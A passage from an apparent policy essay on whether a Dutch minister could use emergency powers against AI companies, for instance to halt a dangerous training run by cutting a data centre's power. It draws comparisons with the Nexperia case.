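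The Netherlands also had an unusually strong position at Nexperia, with the head office in Nijmegen and most wafer production in Europe. Even so, the head office lost control of the Chinese plants. The leading AI developers have their head offices, model weights and keys outside Europe, so a European minister would usually be dealing with the least important part of the company.

The first argument is convincing for a company like Nebius and for Dutch start-ups that hold their own model weights. The second is stronger for most of the AI emergencies people fear. A minister who used the Act against a dangerous training run might succeed for a few days, because cutting a data centre's power stops training even if the order is unlawful. But the customer would have a good case, and the minister would need a better legal basis before a judge heard it.
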